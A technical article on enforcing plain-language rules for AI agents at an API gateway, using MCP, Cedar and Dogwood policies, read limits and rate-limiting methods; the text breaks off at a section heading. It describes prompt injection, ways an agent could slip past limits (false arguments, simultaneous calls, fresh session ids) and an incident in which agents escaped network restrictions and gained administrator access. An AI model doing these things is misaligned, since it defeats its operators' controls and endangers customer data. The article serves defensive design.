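# Plain-language policies for AI agents and their enforcement on API calls: read limits, data scope and export bans

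## Agents, API calls and where a rule can be enforced

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing and calling software tools until it has finished a task. Companies now give agents work that involves customer records, payments and outgoing mail, and they write rules for them much as they would for staff, in ordinary sentences such as "Never export customer data". A set of such sentences is a plain-language policy. To enforce the policy, software must check each action before the agent takes it and block any action that breaks a rule.

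Software that enforces rules on an agent can inspect the agent's tool calls. A tool call is one request by an agent to a tool, with a name and arguments. Marc Brooker points out in *Agent Safety is a Box* (2026) that running a model does nothing to the outside world, and that an agent acts only through its tools. (Brooker works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, or AWS, which sells software for controlling agents.) Most tools use an API, or application programming interface, the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The agent's calls pass through this API layer to the systems that hold the data.

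Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the messages between the two. The application that runs the agent is called the host, and each program that offers tools is called a server (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema (a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types). To use a tool, the host sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments.

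### The running example

A company runs a support agent with four tools:

- `find_customers(query)` searches the customer database.
- `get_customer(id)` returns one customer's record.
- `send_email(to, body)` sends a message.
- `create_report(filter, destination)` collects the records that match a filter and delivers them somewhere.

The company has written three rules for the agent: "Read no more than 50 customers an hour", "See only customers with an open ticket" and "Never export customer data". None of them names a tool, and the schema has no entry for "read", "ticket" or "export". Much of the difficulty of enforcement comes from this mismatch.

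### One call, from proposal to answer

Suppose Dana, a support worker, asks the agent why customer 4812 has not received a refund. The model proposes calling `get_customer` with the id 4812. This proposal is only text until the host turns it into a `tools/call` request and sends it on.

All calls must pass through the company's gateway, a server that can refuse them. The request has headers, which are short labelled lines, followed by a body, which holds the tool name and arguments. One header carries Dana's login token. The company's sign-in service has signed this token, which contains Dana's identity and role.

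The MCP specification of 28 July 2026 adds two more headers. Every request sent over HTTP must name its method in `Mcp-Method` (here `tools/call`), and a tool call must also name its tool in `Mcp-Name` (here `get_customer`). According to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026), gateways and rate limiters can now sort and count calls by these headers without parsing the body. A server that reads the body must reject a request whose headers don't match it. Otherwise, according to the Model Context Protocol's header proposal, a client could name one tool to the gateway and run another. Most policies need more information than these headers provide. The customer's id stays in the body unless the tool's schema marks that argument for copying into a header, and the proposal forbids relying on the copied value for security decisions because a model or a malicious client may have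 chosen it. Calls to a server on the agent's own machine through standard input and output have no headers.

Next comes the policy engine, the program that decides for each call whether the rules allow it. AWS's *Policy Overview* shows how this works in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running agents. The gateway combines the token and the tool call into a request with four parts. For Dana's call they are:

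- principal (who asks): Dana's user ID, with the role and other facts from the token attached as tags
- action (what they ask to do): `get_customer`
- resource (on what): the gateway itself
- context (the other facts of the request): the arguments, here the id 4812

The resource in the third line is the gateway, not the customer. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource is always the gateway, and policy authors can't define new kinds of object. Customer 4812 is therefore just a value among the arguments, and the engine has no record to check for open tickets. A company can partly fill this gap with an interceptor, which is its own code running at the gateway. In AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), the request interceptor runs before the policy check so that it can add facts for the rules to use. It could, for instance,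 look up the ticket.

If the engine allows the call, the gateway forwards it to the tool's server, which queries the database, the first point on the path that holds the record itself. The record then travels back through the gateway, where a second interceptor can inspect or trim it, and the host adds what is left to the model's input. The model can then copy any part of it into the arguments of a later call. If the engine refuses the call, the query never reaches the database. In the version of this check that ships with the Strands Agents toolkit, described in *Cedar Authorization*, the agent receives an explanation of the denial and can try something else.

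| Point on the path | Tool name and arguments | Caller's identity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Writes them | Only what its text contains | After it returns |
| Gateway | Yes (headers alone show the name and any marked arguments) | Yes, from the signed token | Yes, on the way back |
| Policy engine | Yes | Yes, from the signed token | Not in an ordinary rule |
| Database | Only the resulting query | Only if the credentials carry it | Yes, it produces the record |

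How far a rule can rely on these facts depends on where they come from. Dana's role comes from the signed token, so the model cannot change it. But the model writes the arguments. If `get_customer` had an extra argument called `ticket_is_open` and a rule required it to be true, the model could fill in "true" even if the ticket was closed.

### Instructions, gateway or data system

The easiest place to put a rule is in the agent's instructions, the text that a developer gives the model before any task begins. A rule there is only a request, because the model receives "Never export customer data" in the same stream of text as Dana's question, the customer's complaint and the results of earlier calls, and no program checks its next tool call against that sentence. Training makes models inclined to comply, but they can fail at this as they can at anything else. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock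 AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* names two causes of failure, hallucination and prompt injection. In prompt injection, someone plants commands in material that the agent will read, such as a support ticket. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, reports that persistent attackers keep getting past the markers meant to separate instructions from data. It also notes that removing randomness from the model does not help much, since a changed input can still produce a forbidden action.

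Undefended agents break written policies at rates that researchers have measured. Even if those rates were low, a company that relied on instructions could not say in advance which calls are impossible. Brooker gives the example of a refund agent. If a layer outside the agent caps each refund at the purchase price and allows one refund per order, the company can work out the most it could lose without knowing the latest injection technique. Instructions are still useful. Brooker credits careful prompting with better success rates and lower costs, and an agent that knows about a limit can plan for it.

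A check at the gateway runs outside the model and covers all the tools at once. Developers could instead write checks into each tool's code, which AWS considers more reliable than instructions but hard to audit once the logic is spread over many tools. A gateway can't check requests that bypass it, so every request has to go through it, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. AWS tries to meet this requirement by running the agent in an environment whose network settings block all traffic except to the gateway.

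That is harder than it sounds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions during internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards switched off. The restrictions blocked direct connections, but the agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests for them. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes the incident to a failure of complete mediation, which seems right for this case, though some people take such incidents as evidence that no outer layer will hold a capable enough agent. The paper concedes that closing every indirect path is difficult when containment depends on large general-purpose services. If the support agent also had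 a direct database connection, the gateway's rules would bind only the calls that went through the gateway.

The data system can also enforce rules, and it has information that the gateway lacks, such as which customers have open tickets. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a case where sales and finance staff share one agent. The agent's own account has no access to the customer table. For each request, the agent exchanges the user's signed token for temporary credentials, which are valid for 15 minutes and give access only to the part of the table for the user's department. A planted command can still make the agent request another department's invoices, but the request fails. The more common design gives the agent broad credentials and relies on the agent's code to filter the results, so one bug or successful injection exposes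 the whole table.

Not every data store supports this. In the same AWS example, the document search cannot tie its filter to the user's credentials, so the agent's code applies the filter. AWS suggests separate document collections where stricter isolation matters. A database can refuse to release the record for customer 4812, but if it does release it, a later `send_email` call goes through the gateway, not the database. A company that limits both what agents read and what they send out will probably need to enforce its rules at both the database and the gateway.

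### Rules in Cedar

A policy engine needs rules in a form that it can apply without interpretation. AgentCore uses Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules that AWS developed. A Cedar rule either permits or forbids. It states which principal, action and resource it covers, and it may add conditions. Here is a permit rule for the support agent, with AWS's long identifiers shortened:

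```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_customer",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support"
};
```

It lets anyone whose token carries the role "support" call `get_customer` through the agent. A forbid rule looks much the same:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"create_report",
  resource
)
unless {
  context.input.destination == "internal_dashboard"
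};
```

This rule blocks reports to any destination other than the internal dashboard. It is a first, very partial version of the export ban because it doesn't restrict `send_email`.

According to the Cedar documentation, the engine evaluates all the rules and denies the request if any forbid rule matches. If no forbid rule matches, it allows the request if any permit rule does. If no rule matches, it denies the request (deny by default). The order of the rules makes no difference.

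With only these two rules loaded, Dana's `get_customer` call goes through. Calls to `find_customers` and `send_email` fail because no rule permits them. A report to an outside address fails because the forbid rule matches. A report to the internal dashboard also fails, which may surprise the rule's author. The `unless` clause exempts that destination from the ban, but no rule permits `create_report`. The list of tools that AgentCore gives the agent also omits any that the rules would always deny, so here it would contain only `get_customer`.

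However, Cedar skips any rule that produces an error during evaluation, so a forbid rule that fails won't block the requests it was meant to block. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request whenever any rule failed, but decided against it because one faulty new rule could then shut down an application that had worked well with a hundred others. AgentCore reduces the risk of skipped rules by checking each rule against the tools' schema beforehand, which catches references to tools or arguments that do not exist.

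AWS gives several reasons for choosing Cedar for agents. It considers ordinary language too ambiguous for security decisions, and general programming languages such as Python too hard to analyze. Cedar has no loops and keeps no state, so each evaluation finishes quickly, and an auditor who is not a programmer can follow a short rule. AWS puts the most stress on the fact that software can translate Cedar rules into mathematical formulas and check them before any agent runs. In one of its examples, a refund rule requires a customer to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" when the writer meant either, and the analysis proves that the rule can never permit anything. In another, one rule permits Gold customers refunds under $100 while a second forbids them refunds under $500, and the analysis detects that the second cancels the first. AWS is describing its own product, but anyone can test these claims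 because the analysis tool is also open source.

The same design prevents Cedar from taking earlier requests into account. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes standard Cedar rules as stateless, meaning that they consider only the current request. When the agent makes its fifty-first `get_customer` call within an hour, the engine receives the same principal, action and resource as it did for the first, plus a customer id that doesn't show how many calls came before. A Cedar condition therefore can't express "no more than 50 an hour" unless another component keeps the count. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, addresses this gap. MCP doesn't supply the missing history either. Its July 2026 release removed the protocol's own session identifier, so requests are no longer linked to earlier ones unless the application adds a link.

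## What a plain-language rule has to settle before a machine can apply it

Turning "Read no more than 50 customers an hour" into a rule that a policy engine can apply takes at least eight decisions, and the wording fully settles only one of them.

| Part of the rule | What the sentence provides | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who the rule binds | Nothing | The support agent alone, or every agent the company runs |
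| Action | "Read" | Only `get_customer`, or also `find_customers` and `create_report` |
| What it counts | "Customers" | Whether a second look at the same customer counts again |
| Key (what gets its own count) | Nothing | Each agent, each support worker or the company as a whole |
| Window | "An hour" | The past 60 minutes, or the hour on the clock |
| Threshold | "No more than 50" | Nothing: the 51st is too many |
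| Attempts or completed calls | Nothing | Whether a refused or failed call uses up some of the allowance |
| Exceptions | Nothing | Whether anyone can lift the limit, for example during an outage |

AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, the guidance for its translator from prose to Cedar, gives a shorter list of what a rule should specify: who may act, what they may do and when. That is enough for Cedar, which evaluates each call by itself. But a limit depends on a count of calls, so its rule must also specify a key, a window and whether attempts count.

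*AgentSpec* (2025), a research language for rules on agents, divides a rule into a triggering event, conditions and an enforcement step. That step can be milder than a refusal, such as asking a person to confirm. AWS's engine can only allow or refuse, so a company that wants a person to approve large refunds has to make approval a separate tool call and require it before the refund.

Exceptions are easy to get wrong because a forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Suppose a company's policy bans reports to outside destinations on page one and allows a monthly report to the auditors on page nine. If a translator turns these into a forbid rule and a permit rule, the engine will block the auditors' report. The exception has to go inside the forbid rule, in an `unless` clause.

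### Three readings of "per-customer"

Suppose a manager tidies up the first rule and writes "a per-customer read limit of 50 an hour". This sounds more exact than the original, but it has at least three readings:

- **Per record:** agents may read any one customer's record up to 50 times an hour.
- **Per agent:** each agent may read up to 50 different customers an hour.
- **Per client company:** "customer" means a business that pays for the software. If a vendor runs support agents for many client companies, each client gets 50 reads an hour, shared among all its agents.

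The readings give different results on simple cases. In each row below, all 60 reads happen within an hour and concern one client company.

| Case | Per record | Per agent | Per client company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reads one customer 60 times | Blocks the last 10 | Allows all 60 | Blocks the last 10 |
| One agent reads 60 customers once each | Allows all 60 | Blocks the last 10 | Blocks the last 10 |
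| Two agents read 30 customers each, with no overlap | Allows all 60 | Allows all 60 | Blocks the last 10 |

A per-record limit would catch an agent stuck in a loop, requesting the same record repeatedly. It does almost nothing against bulk copying, since an agent could read every customer's record without reading any of them more than 50 times. A per-agent limit caps how many people's data one agent can collect, but adding a second agent doubles the total.

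The per-company limit isn't always the safe choice, even though it blocks something in all three cases. A client with twenty agents would average two and a half reads an hour per agent. The limit also isn't always the strictest. If one agent serves two client companies and reads 30 customers of each, the per-agent limit blocks the last 10 reads, while the per-company limit allows all 60.

Dogwood, the AWS language for rules that depend on earlier calls, has separate operators for two of these readings. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) lists `count_within`, for how many times something happened, and `count_distinct_within`, for how many different values occurred. A per-record limit needs `count_within`, and a per-agent limit needs `count_distinct_within`. Sharing one count among several agents is harder in AgentCore, where AWS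 keeps each count within a single session.

Written out in full, the per-record reading looks like this. The rule follows the pattern of a refund limit in AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, with identifiers shortened:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_customer",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long). (
    (count for (t: Timepoint). where (
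      formerly within 1h (
        Action::"get_customer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.id: context.input.id
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == n && n > 50
  )
};
```

The rule shows most of the decisions from the table at the start of the section. The window is `1h`, the threshold is `n > 50`, and `request` makes the rule count attempts. The most important line, `input.id: context.input.id`, restricts the count to earlier calls with the same customer id as the present one. Without it, the rule would cap all `get_customer` calls in the session at 50, regardless of customer. That is a fourth reading, and perhaps the one a hurried programmer would choose.

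### AWS's advice on wording

AWS has offered translation from plain language to Cedar as a standard feature since March 2026, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It later extended the feature to Dogwood. AWS mostly advises policy authors to write rules that leave less open to interpretation.

The Cedar guidance pairs incomplete or vague rules with corrected versions. "Allow processing refunds under $500" is incomplete because it doesn't say who may process them, so AWS replaces it with "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500". "Allow users to access data" becomes "Allow users to view patient records", and a transfer of a "reasonable" amount becomes one of less than $10,000. A numeric limit must also use the same unit as the tool. If a refund tool counts in cents, a limit of 2500 stops refunds at $25.

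The guidance also warns against conditions of the form "A or B and C". Suppose the support agent may see customers with "an open ticket or an overdue invoice and a support contract". The agent can see a customer with an open ticket and no contract if the contract requirement applies only to overdue invoices, but not if it applies to both. AWS recommends brackets, but one of the sentences it offers as examples to follow allows a change when "the coverage type is liability or collision and the policy is active". This has the same form, and readers rely on their knowledge of insurance to interpret it correctly.

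For rules that look back at earlier calls, AWS tells rule writers to specify whether they mean the attempt or the outcome, for example by replacing the ambiguous "after a transfer" with "after a transfer succeeds". Limits usually concern attempts, because simultaneous calls can get past a limit that counts only completed ones. In an AWS example retold by InfoQ, an agent with a $5,000 cap requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all three go through. If it adds up requests, the engine refuses the third. A support agent could likewise get past a limit of 50 completed reads by sending 60 `get_customer` calls at once.

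When a rule requires one step before another, the first step usually has to succeed. In AWS's banking example, one rule requires the agent to verify a caller's identity in the 15 minutes before a transfer. The translated rule requires a completed check of the same account with a result of "verified". If an attempt were enough, the agent could make the transfer even after the caller failed the check.

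AWS's documentation is inconsistent about what counts as an attempt. The wording advice includes refused calls, but according to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the engine records a `request` event for each authorized request and an `error` event for a refused one. An agent that retries once a minute makes 60 attempts an hour. If refused calls count, it stays above 50 and never regains access. If they don't, it can read again once its earlier reads are more than an hour old. A company would have to test which happens.

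The time window also needs a number. According to AWS, "within the past 30 minutes" can be translated but "recently" cannot. Dogwood measures its windows back from the call under review, so a limit that resets at midnight needs a different control. InfoQ lists clock-based windows among the planned additions.

A rule must also specify exactly where its limit falls. "More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action, which AWS notes is usually the one the rule exists to stop. One extra read hardly matters when the limit is 50 customers, but it matters a great deal when the limit is one, because the engine includes the current call in its count. A rule that forbids refunds once there has been "at least one" request would refuse the first refund.

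### What a policy leaves unsaid

All three of the company's rules are restrictions. Employees given these rules would assume they could still look up customers and answer email, because their job includes both. A policy engine that denies by default allows only the calls that a rule permits. If a translator turns the three sentences into three forbid rules and the company loads nothing else, the engine refuses every call. AWS therefore tells policy authors to pair a limit with a permit rule for the same tool.

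Someone therefore also has to write the permissions and know whether each list of allowed cases is complete. "The agent may look up customers and send email" could be a complete list or a couple of examples. A deny-by-default system always treats it as complete, so it blocks `create_report` even if the author only forgot to list it. The company could instead permit all four tools and rely on its bans, but then any call the author forgot to ban goes through.

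A tool that the policy doesn't mention is blocked, but a missing condition on a permitted tool makes the permission broader. AWS's list of common mistakes includes a sentence that lets certain users update insurance coverage without specifying which coverage. The sentence is unambiguous and translates easily into permission to update all coverage, including coverage under lapsed policies.

The word "only" is especially easy to mistranslate. "See only customers with an open ticket" could become a rule that permits `get_customer` when a ticket is open, or one that forbids it unless a ticket is open. If another rule already lets anyone in the support role call `get_customer`, adding the permit rule changes nothing, because the agent can still read every customer. The forbid rule restricts the agent even if other rules permit the call.

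AWS's translator sometimes turns a prohibition into a permit rule. In AWS's bank example, "Do not initiate a transfer unless" the caller's identity has been verified becomes a rule that permits transfers by verified callers. This works as long as no other rule permits transfers. If a colleague later adds a broader permit rule, transfers no longer require the identity check, even though nobody changed the original rule.

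Greenlight, AWS's newest product in this area, is a service in preview that uses a language model to draft policies from a company's procedures and logs. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that it denies access to tools and network destinations by default. In CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the launch, the analyst Shashi Bellamkonda asks whether the service allows an action that nobody has written a rule for, blocks it or passes it to a person. Greenlight blocks the action if it needs a tool that nobody approved. The question is harder to answer when the agent uses an approved tool in an unforeseen way, such as putting forty customers' addresses in the body of a permitted `send_email` call.

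### Whether vagueness is worth keeping

Managers may object that this precision discards something useful. Staff policies are often vague because the people who apply them have judgment. Bellamkonda says a finance department can set a refund cap, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Frank Dickson, another analyst in the CBINEWS report, adds that most companies keep their policies in folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees or in exceptions that nobody wrote down. A fixed limit of 50 would stop the support agent partway through an outage affecting 200 customers, even though any sensible supervisor would waive it.

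This is a good defence of words like "reasonable", which leave a person to decide case by case, but not of "per-customer", which could mean any of three definite limits. An employee who had to guess among them would be no better off than a machine.

Vague wording also loses its flexibility when someone turns it into a compiled rule, a formal rule made from the prose before the agent runs. The compiled rule needs a definite condition, so the person or system translating the prose picks one, and it then applies to every call. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Ruba Borno, who heads AWS's partner business, describes Greenlight as letting customers "write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them", and these choices are made between those two steps.

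The bank example contains two such choices. One of the bank's rules blocks a transfer if the total "transferred" in the past 12 hours would exceed $50,000, but doesn't specify whether failed transfers count. The translator counted every attempt, which AWS calls the safer reading for a cap. It probably is, but a customer whose $30,000 transfer fails for a technical reason can't retry it within the next 12 hours, because the two attempts add up to $60,000. Another rule rejects dispute filings that contain a Social Security number. The software that detects these numbers returns a confidence score, and the bank hadn't set a cut-off, so the translator used the default of 0.2.

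Greenlight flags rules that conflict, but that check won't expose choices like these, because each reading of "per-customer" is consistent by itself. Dickson says a mathematical proof can show that a rulebook agrees with itself, but not that it is the right rulebook. Greenlight's other check is more useful here because, according to Pogorelec, it shows teams which recorded calls a proposed change would block before they accept it. If the log contains an hour in which one agent read 60 customers' records once each, a per-agent limit would block ten calls and a per-record limit would block none, so the manager could see which limit the translator had picked.

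Making a rule precise takes work, since security, legal, communications and finance staff may all have to agree on it first, as Bellamkonda notes. But a precise rule can still leave room for human judgment. AWS translates a requirement that a supervisor approve refunds above $500 into a ban on those refunds, with an exception if the supervisor approved that particular charge in the past 30 minutes. The support company could likewise refuse access to a 51st customer's data unless a supervisor has recently approved more. A supervisor would then decide whether to raise the limit during an outage, and it would otherwise stay at 50.

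## Read limits: what is counted, for whom and over what time

The software's counting method affects how many reads a rule such as "Read no more than 50 customers an hour" allows, even after the company has settled the wording. Under two common methods, an agent can make 100 reads in an hour without breaking a limit of 50.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest method is a fixed window. The program counts reads from the start of each clock hour, refuses any after the fiftieth and resets the count when the next hour begins. It stores little more than one number for each key. However, an agent could read 50 customer records at 10:59 and 50 more at 11:00, collecting 100 records in about a minute without exceeding the limit in either hour.

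A sliding log avoids this by storing a timestamp for every read. When a new request arrives, the program deletes all timestamps more than 60 minutes old and counts the rest. If 50 remain, it refuses the request. No stretch of 60 minutes can then contain more than 50 reads, which is what most people would take the sentence to mean. The program must store up to 50 timestamps for each key.

A token bucket holds at most B tokens, and each read uses one. (These tokens are unrelated to login tokens.) New tokens arrive at a steady rate r until the bucket is full, and a read fails if the bucket is empty. A full bucket therefore allows up to B + rt reads in time t. To keep every hour to 50 reads, B and the hourly refill must total at most 50, for example with B = 10 and r = 40 an hour. Setting both to 50 would allow up to 100 reads in the first hour.

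| Method | Most reads in any 60 minutes | Most reads in one minute | Steady reads an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window of 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Sliding log of 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bucket with B = 50, r = 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Bucket with B = 10, r = 40 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

The smaller bucket keeps to the limit but blocks some reads that the written rule allows. It gains one token every 90 seconds. If Dana asks the agent to compare 15 customers, ten reads go through immediately and the other five take seven and a half minutes. A bucket of 40 would allow all 15 immediately, but to keep to the limit it could gain only 10 tokens an hour.

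Product documentation is often imprecise about how many calls a limit allows. Rivano's *Rate-limit a tool*, part of a gateway manual, suggests a refill of one token a second and a burst of 10 for a quota of 60 calls a minute. Those settings allow 70 calls in the first minute. The extra 10 hardly matter for protecting a server from overload, but they would matter if the company had promised its customers a strict limit.

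### Calls, records and customers

Suppose Dana asks about a customer called Smith. The agent calls `find_customers`, which returns records for 30 customers. It then calls `get_customer` for three of them, and calls it twice for one of the three. The agent has made five calls and received 34 records about 30 different customers. A limit of 50 could apply to calls, records or different customers.

The company's rule is about "customers", so counting different people fits it best. A token bucket can't do this because it stores only a number of tokens, not which customers the agent has looked up. The program needs a sliding log that contains customer ids as well as times. The company must protect that log too, since it shows who looked up which customers.

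Searches are harder to limit than single reads. A broad `find_customers` query might return 5,000 people, yet it passes through the gateway as one call, and its arguments don't show how many customers match. The company learns the number only after the database has fetched the records.

The first is to cap the page size, so that `find_customers` returns at most 10 people per call. Five searches can then return at most 50 people, so an ordinary call counter can enforce the limit. But a search that finds one person uses as much of the allowance as a search that finds ten.

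The company can avoid that waste by reserving part of the allowance. Before each search, the counter deducts the most reads the search could use, and afterwards it adds back any that weren't used. If 12 reads remain and the cap is 10, the counter drops to 2 when the search starts. If the search finds three people, the counter adds back seven reads and rises to 9.

AgentCore's gateway does something similar for calls to language models, which it measures in tokens (here, units of text). According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, it estimates the size of the input, deducts that before forwarding the call, and corrects the figure when the model's provider reports the actual use. This reservation doesn't cover the output, so the total can exceed the limit. In *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*, Kamino (2026) set a limit of 300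 tokens a minute and sent calls with about 21 tokens of input and 191 of output each. The gateway allowed three calls and refused the fourth. A reservation for customer records would therefore have to cover the largest possible result, so the tool still needs a page-size cap.

The company can also let the search run and have an interceptor at the gateway count the records before the model receives them. If 5,000 arrive and the allowance is 12, the interceptor can block the response or pass on only 12 records. This gives an exact count without any change to the tool, but the database still retrieves all 5,000 records and the gateway briefly holds them. If the interceptor shortens the list, it also has to include a notice for the agent, or the agent may tell Dana that only 12 customers match.

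Withholding results doesn't work for `create_report`, which sends records directly to their destination and may return only a confirmation. The records have already been sent when the interceptor runs, so the company has to limit the size of a report before the call runs.

### Writing the limit in Dogwood

AWS released Dogwood in August 2026 to add the history of an agent's actions, which Cedar's rules lack. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (AWS, 2026) gives a reason beyond rate limits to track this history: a call may be safe by itself but harmful after the agent has read data from an untrusted source.

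AgentCore keeps a history of events for Dogwood rules to search. Each event records the tool, its arguments and the caller, plus the result if the call has completed. As InfoQ explains, Dogwood turns a condition about the past into a single extra field in the request's context and fills it in from the history. Cedar then makes the decision as usual.

Besides the two counting operators, `count_within` and `count_distinct_within`, Dogwood has `formerly`, which tests whether an event happened within a window, and `sum_within`, which adds up a value such as the amounts of several transfers. All four are shorthand for longer expressions. The rule below limits the agent to 50 different customers an hour. It adapts the longer form that AWS uses in its published rate limits, again with shortened identifiers:

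```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"get_customer",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (n: Long). (
    (count for (c: String). where (
      formerly within 1h (
        Action::"get_customer"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.id: c
        }
      )
    )) == n && n > 50
  )
};
```

Here `c` stands for a customer id. The engine counts the different ids that appeared in `get_customer` requests during the past hour and calls the total `n`. A second request for customer 4812 doesn't increase `n`, unlike in the per-record rule, which counted points in time and so added one for every call. After requesting 50 different customers, the agent can request any of them again, but a request for a new one brings `n` to 51 and the rule blocks it.

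AWS's documentation doesn't make clear whether refused requests count toward `n`. If they do, `n` stays at 51 after the refusal, and the agent can't return even to customers it has already read until one of the 51 drops out of the past hour. A single mistaken id could then stop Dana's work for most of an hour. If refused requests don't count, the agent loses access only to new customers, and the mistaken id would have no lasting effect.

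Dogwood measures the window back from each call, so it behaves like a sliding log and has no gap at 11:00. It also has a sliding log's drawbacks. InfoQ reports that evaluation can take longer as the history grows and that AWS does not intend its open-source interpreter for production use. Anyone who builds a production version needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. They also have to keep each client company's history separate and decide how long to retain it.

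### The logic behind the rule

Dogwood's operators come from metric first-order temporal logic, which computer scientists developed for checking statements about sequences of events. "Metric" means that the logic can measure time, and "first-order" means that it can refer to every customer or some customer without naming one. In this kind of notation, the read limit is:

```
for every agent a, at every moment:
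#{ c : ◆[0,60] read(a, c) } ≤ 50
```

The expression `read(a, c)` is true when agent a reads customer c. The diamond with its interval means "at some point in the past 60 minutes", which Dogwood writes as `formerly within 1h`. The outer part counts the customers that agent a has read in that time.

Basic temporal logic can require one event to precede another, but it can't count or add. Basin, Klaedtke, Marinovic and Zalinescu dealt with counts and totals in *Monitoring of temporal first-order properties with aggregations* (2015), which is cited in *Symbolic Monitoring against Specifications Parametric in Time and Data* (2019). Three of them also wrote about MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against rules in this logic.

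*From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) gives a banking example for MonPoly in which no user may have more than five withdrawal peaks in 31 days. A peak is a withdrawal of at least twice an average computed over the past 31 days. A simpler rule, a withdrawal limit, adds up each user's withdrawals over the period and compares the total with a cap. The support agent's read limit works the same way, but it counts customers instead of summing withdrawals.

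According to the same paper, an evaluation of MonPoly found its rules easier to maintain than the much longer equivalent database queries. This is a good argument for a specialized language, especially if a company has many limits. But MonPoly checks events in a log, while AgentCore has to decide before a tool runs, so AgentCore's rules can refer only to the past and the current request. According to InfoQ, AWS plans for Dogwood to support rules about what must eventually happen.

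### Calls that arrive together

The table works through AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap.

| Request | Total of completed transfers | Total of requests |
|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0, so the rule allows it | $2,000, so the rule allows it |
| Second $2,000 | $0, so the rule allows it | $4,000, so the rule allows it |
| Third $2,000 | $0, so the rule allows it | $6,000, so the rule blocks it |

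Adding the current transfer to the completed total wouldn't help, because each check would then come to $2,000. The two rules differ by one word in Dogwood, where `response` counts completed calls and `request` counts calls as soon as they arrive.

Calls made one after another can cause the same problem. AWS says its system records a response shortly after the call completes, so if an agent makes another call immediately, the decision on that call may be based on an incomplete history. AWS advises developers to wait for the record when one call depends on another. That works for a cooperative program, but a limit should hold even when the caller doesn't wait.

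A limit on records returned is especially vulnerable to simultaneous calls because the number of records isn't known until the search finishes. If the agent sends ten broad searches at once, a rule that adds up completed results checks each search against the same total. The interceptor can still enforce the limit by withholding responses, provided it deducts each result from the allowance before releasing it.

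Dogwood can't hold back a response, but it can reserve records in advance if the search tool has a suitable argument. Suppose the company adds `max_results` to `find_customers` and makes the tool obey it. A rule can then add up the number of customers the agent has asked for:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"find_customers",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  exists (total: Long). (
    (sum m for (m: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (
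      formerly within 1h (
        Action::"find_customers"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.max_results: m
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == total && total > 50
  )
};
```

Five searches for up to 10 customers each reach the limit of 50, so a sixth fails. The time `t` keeps equal values from different searches separate. Without it, two searches for 10 customers each would probably add 10 to the total instead of 20.

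The model writes `max_results`, but it gains nothing by understating it, because the tool then returns fewer people. A false `ticket_is_open` would have no such drawback for the model. The `max_results` rule also never refunds the unused part of a reservation. A search for up to 10 customers uses up 10 of the agent's allowance even if it finds one, so the agent would have to ask for small pages to make its allowance last.

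### A new session starts a new count

The Dogwood rule counts events in a session, and its count doesn't refer to Dana or the agent. A session is a series of calls grouped under one identifier. AWS requires the calling program to create that identifier and send it in a header with each request. If the program changes the identifier, the history starts from zero.

In the support agent, the host writes the header and none of the four tools lets the model change it, so the model can't reset its own count. But the host might open a new session for every conversation. If Dana has 20 conversations in an hour, the agent could then read 1,000 different customers' records without exceeding 50 in any session. An agent that can run its own code and reach the gateway directly might also choose a new identifier at any time. AWS therefore warns that a session limit is not a security control against a determined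 caller.

A stricter rule in Dogwood can't fix this. A rule can match the caller identity recorded in each event, but that only narrows the search within the current session and can't bring in events from other sessions.

AWS also limits the window in these rules to 24 hours, so Dogwood can't express a weekly limit. Each policy engine can have at most 25 rules that use history, so a software vendor that wrote a separate read limit for each client company could cover only 25 clients. Each of these rules can have up to three operators for past events.

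Editing a policy can reset the counts. When someone adds or updates a rule that uses history, AWS ends the active sessions on that engine because their records no longer match the current rules. The next call in an old session fails, and the program has to start a new session with no history. An agent that had read 50 customers' data by 10:30 could then read another 50 customers' data before 11:00.

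A missing identifier is less dangerous, because a request without a session ID fails if the engine contains any rule that uses history. The caller can't switch off counting by omitting the header, though it can still start a new count.

### Choosing an identity for the count

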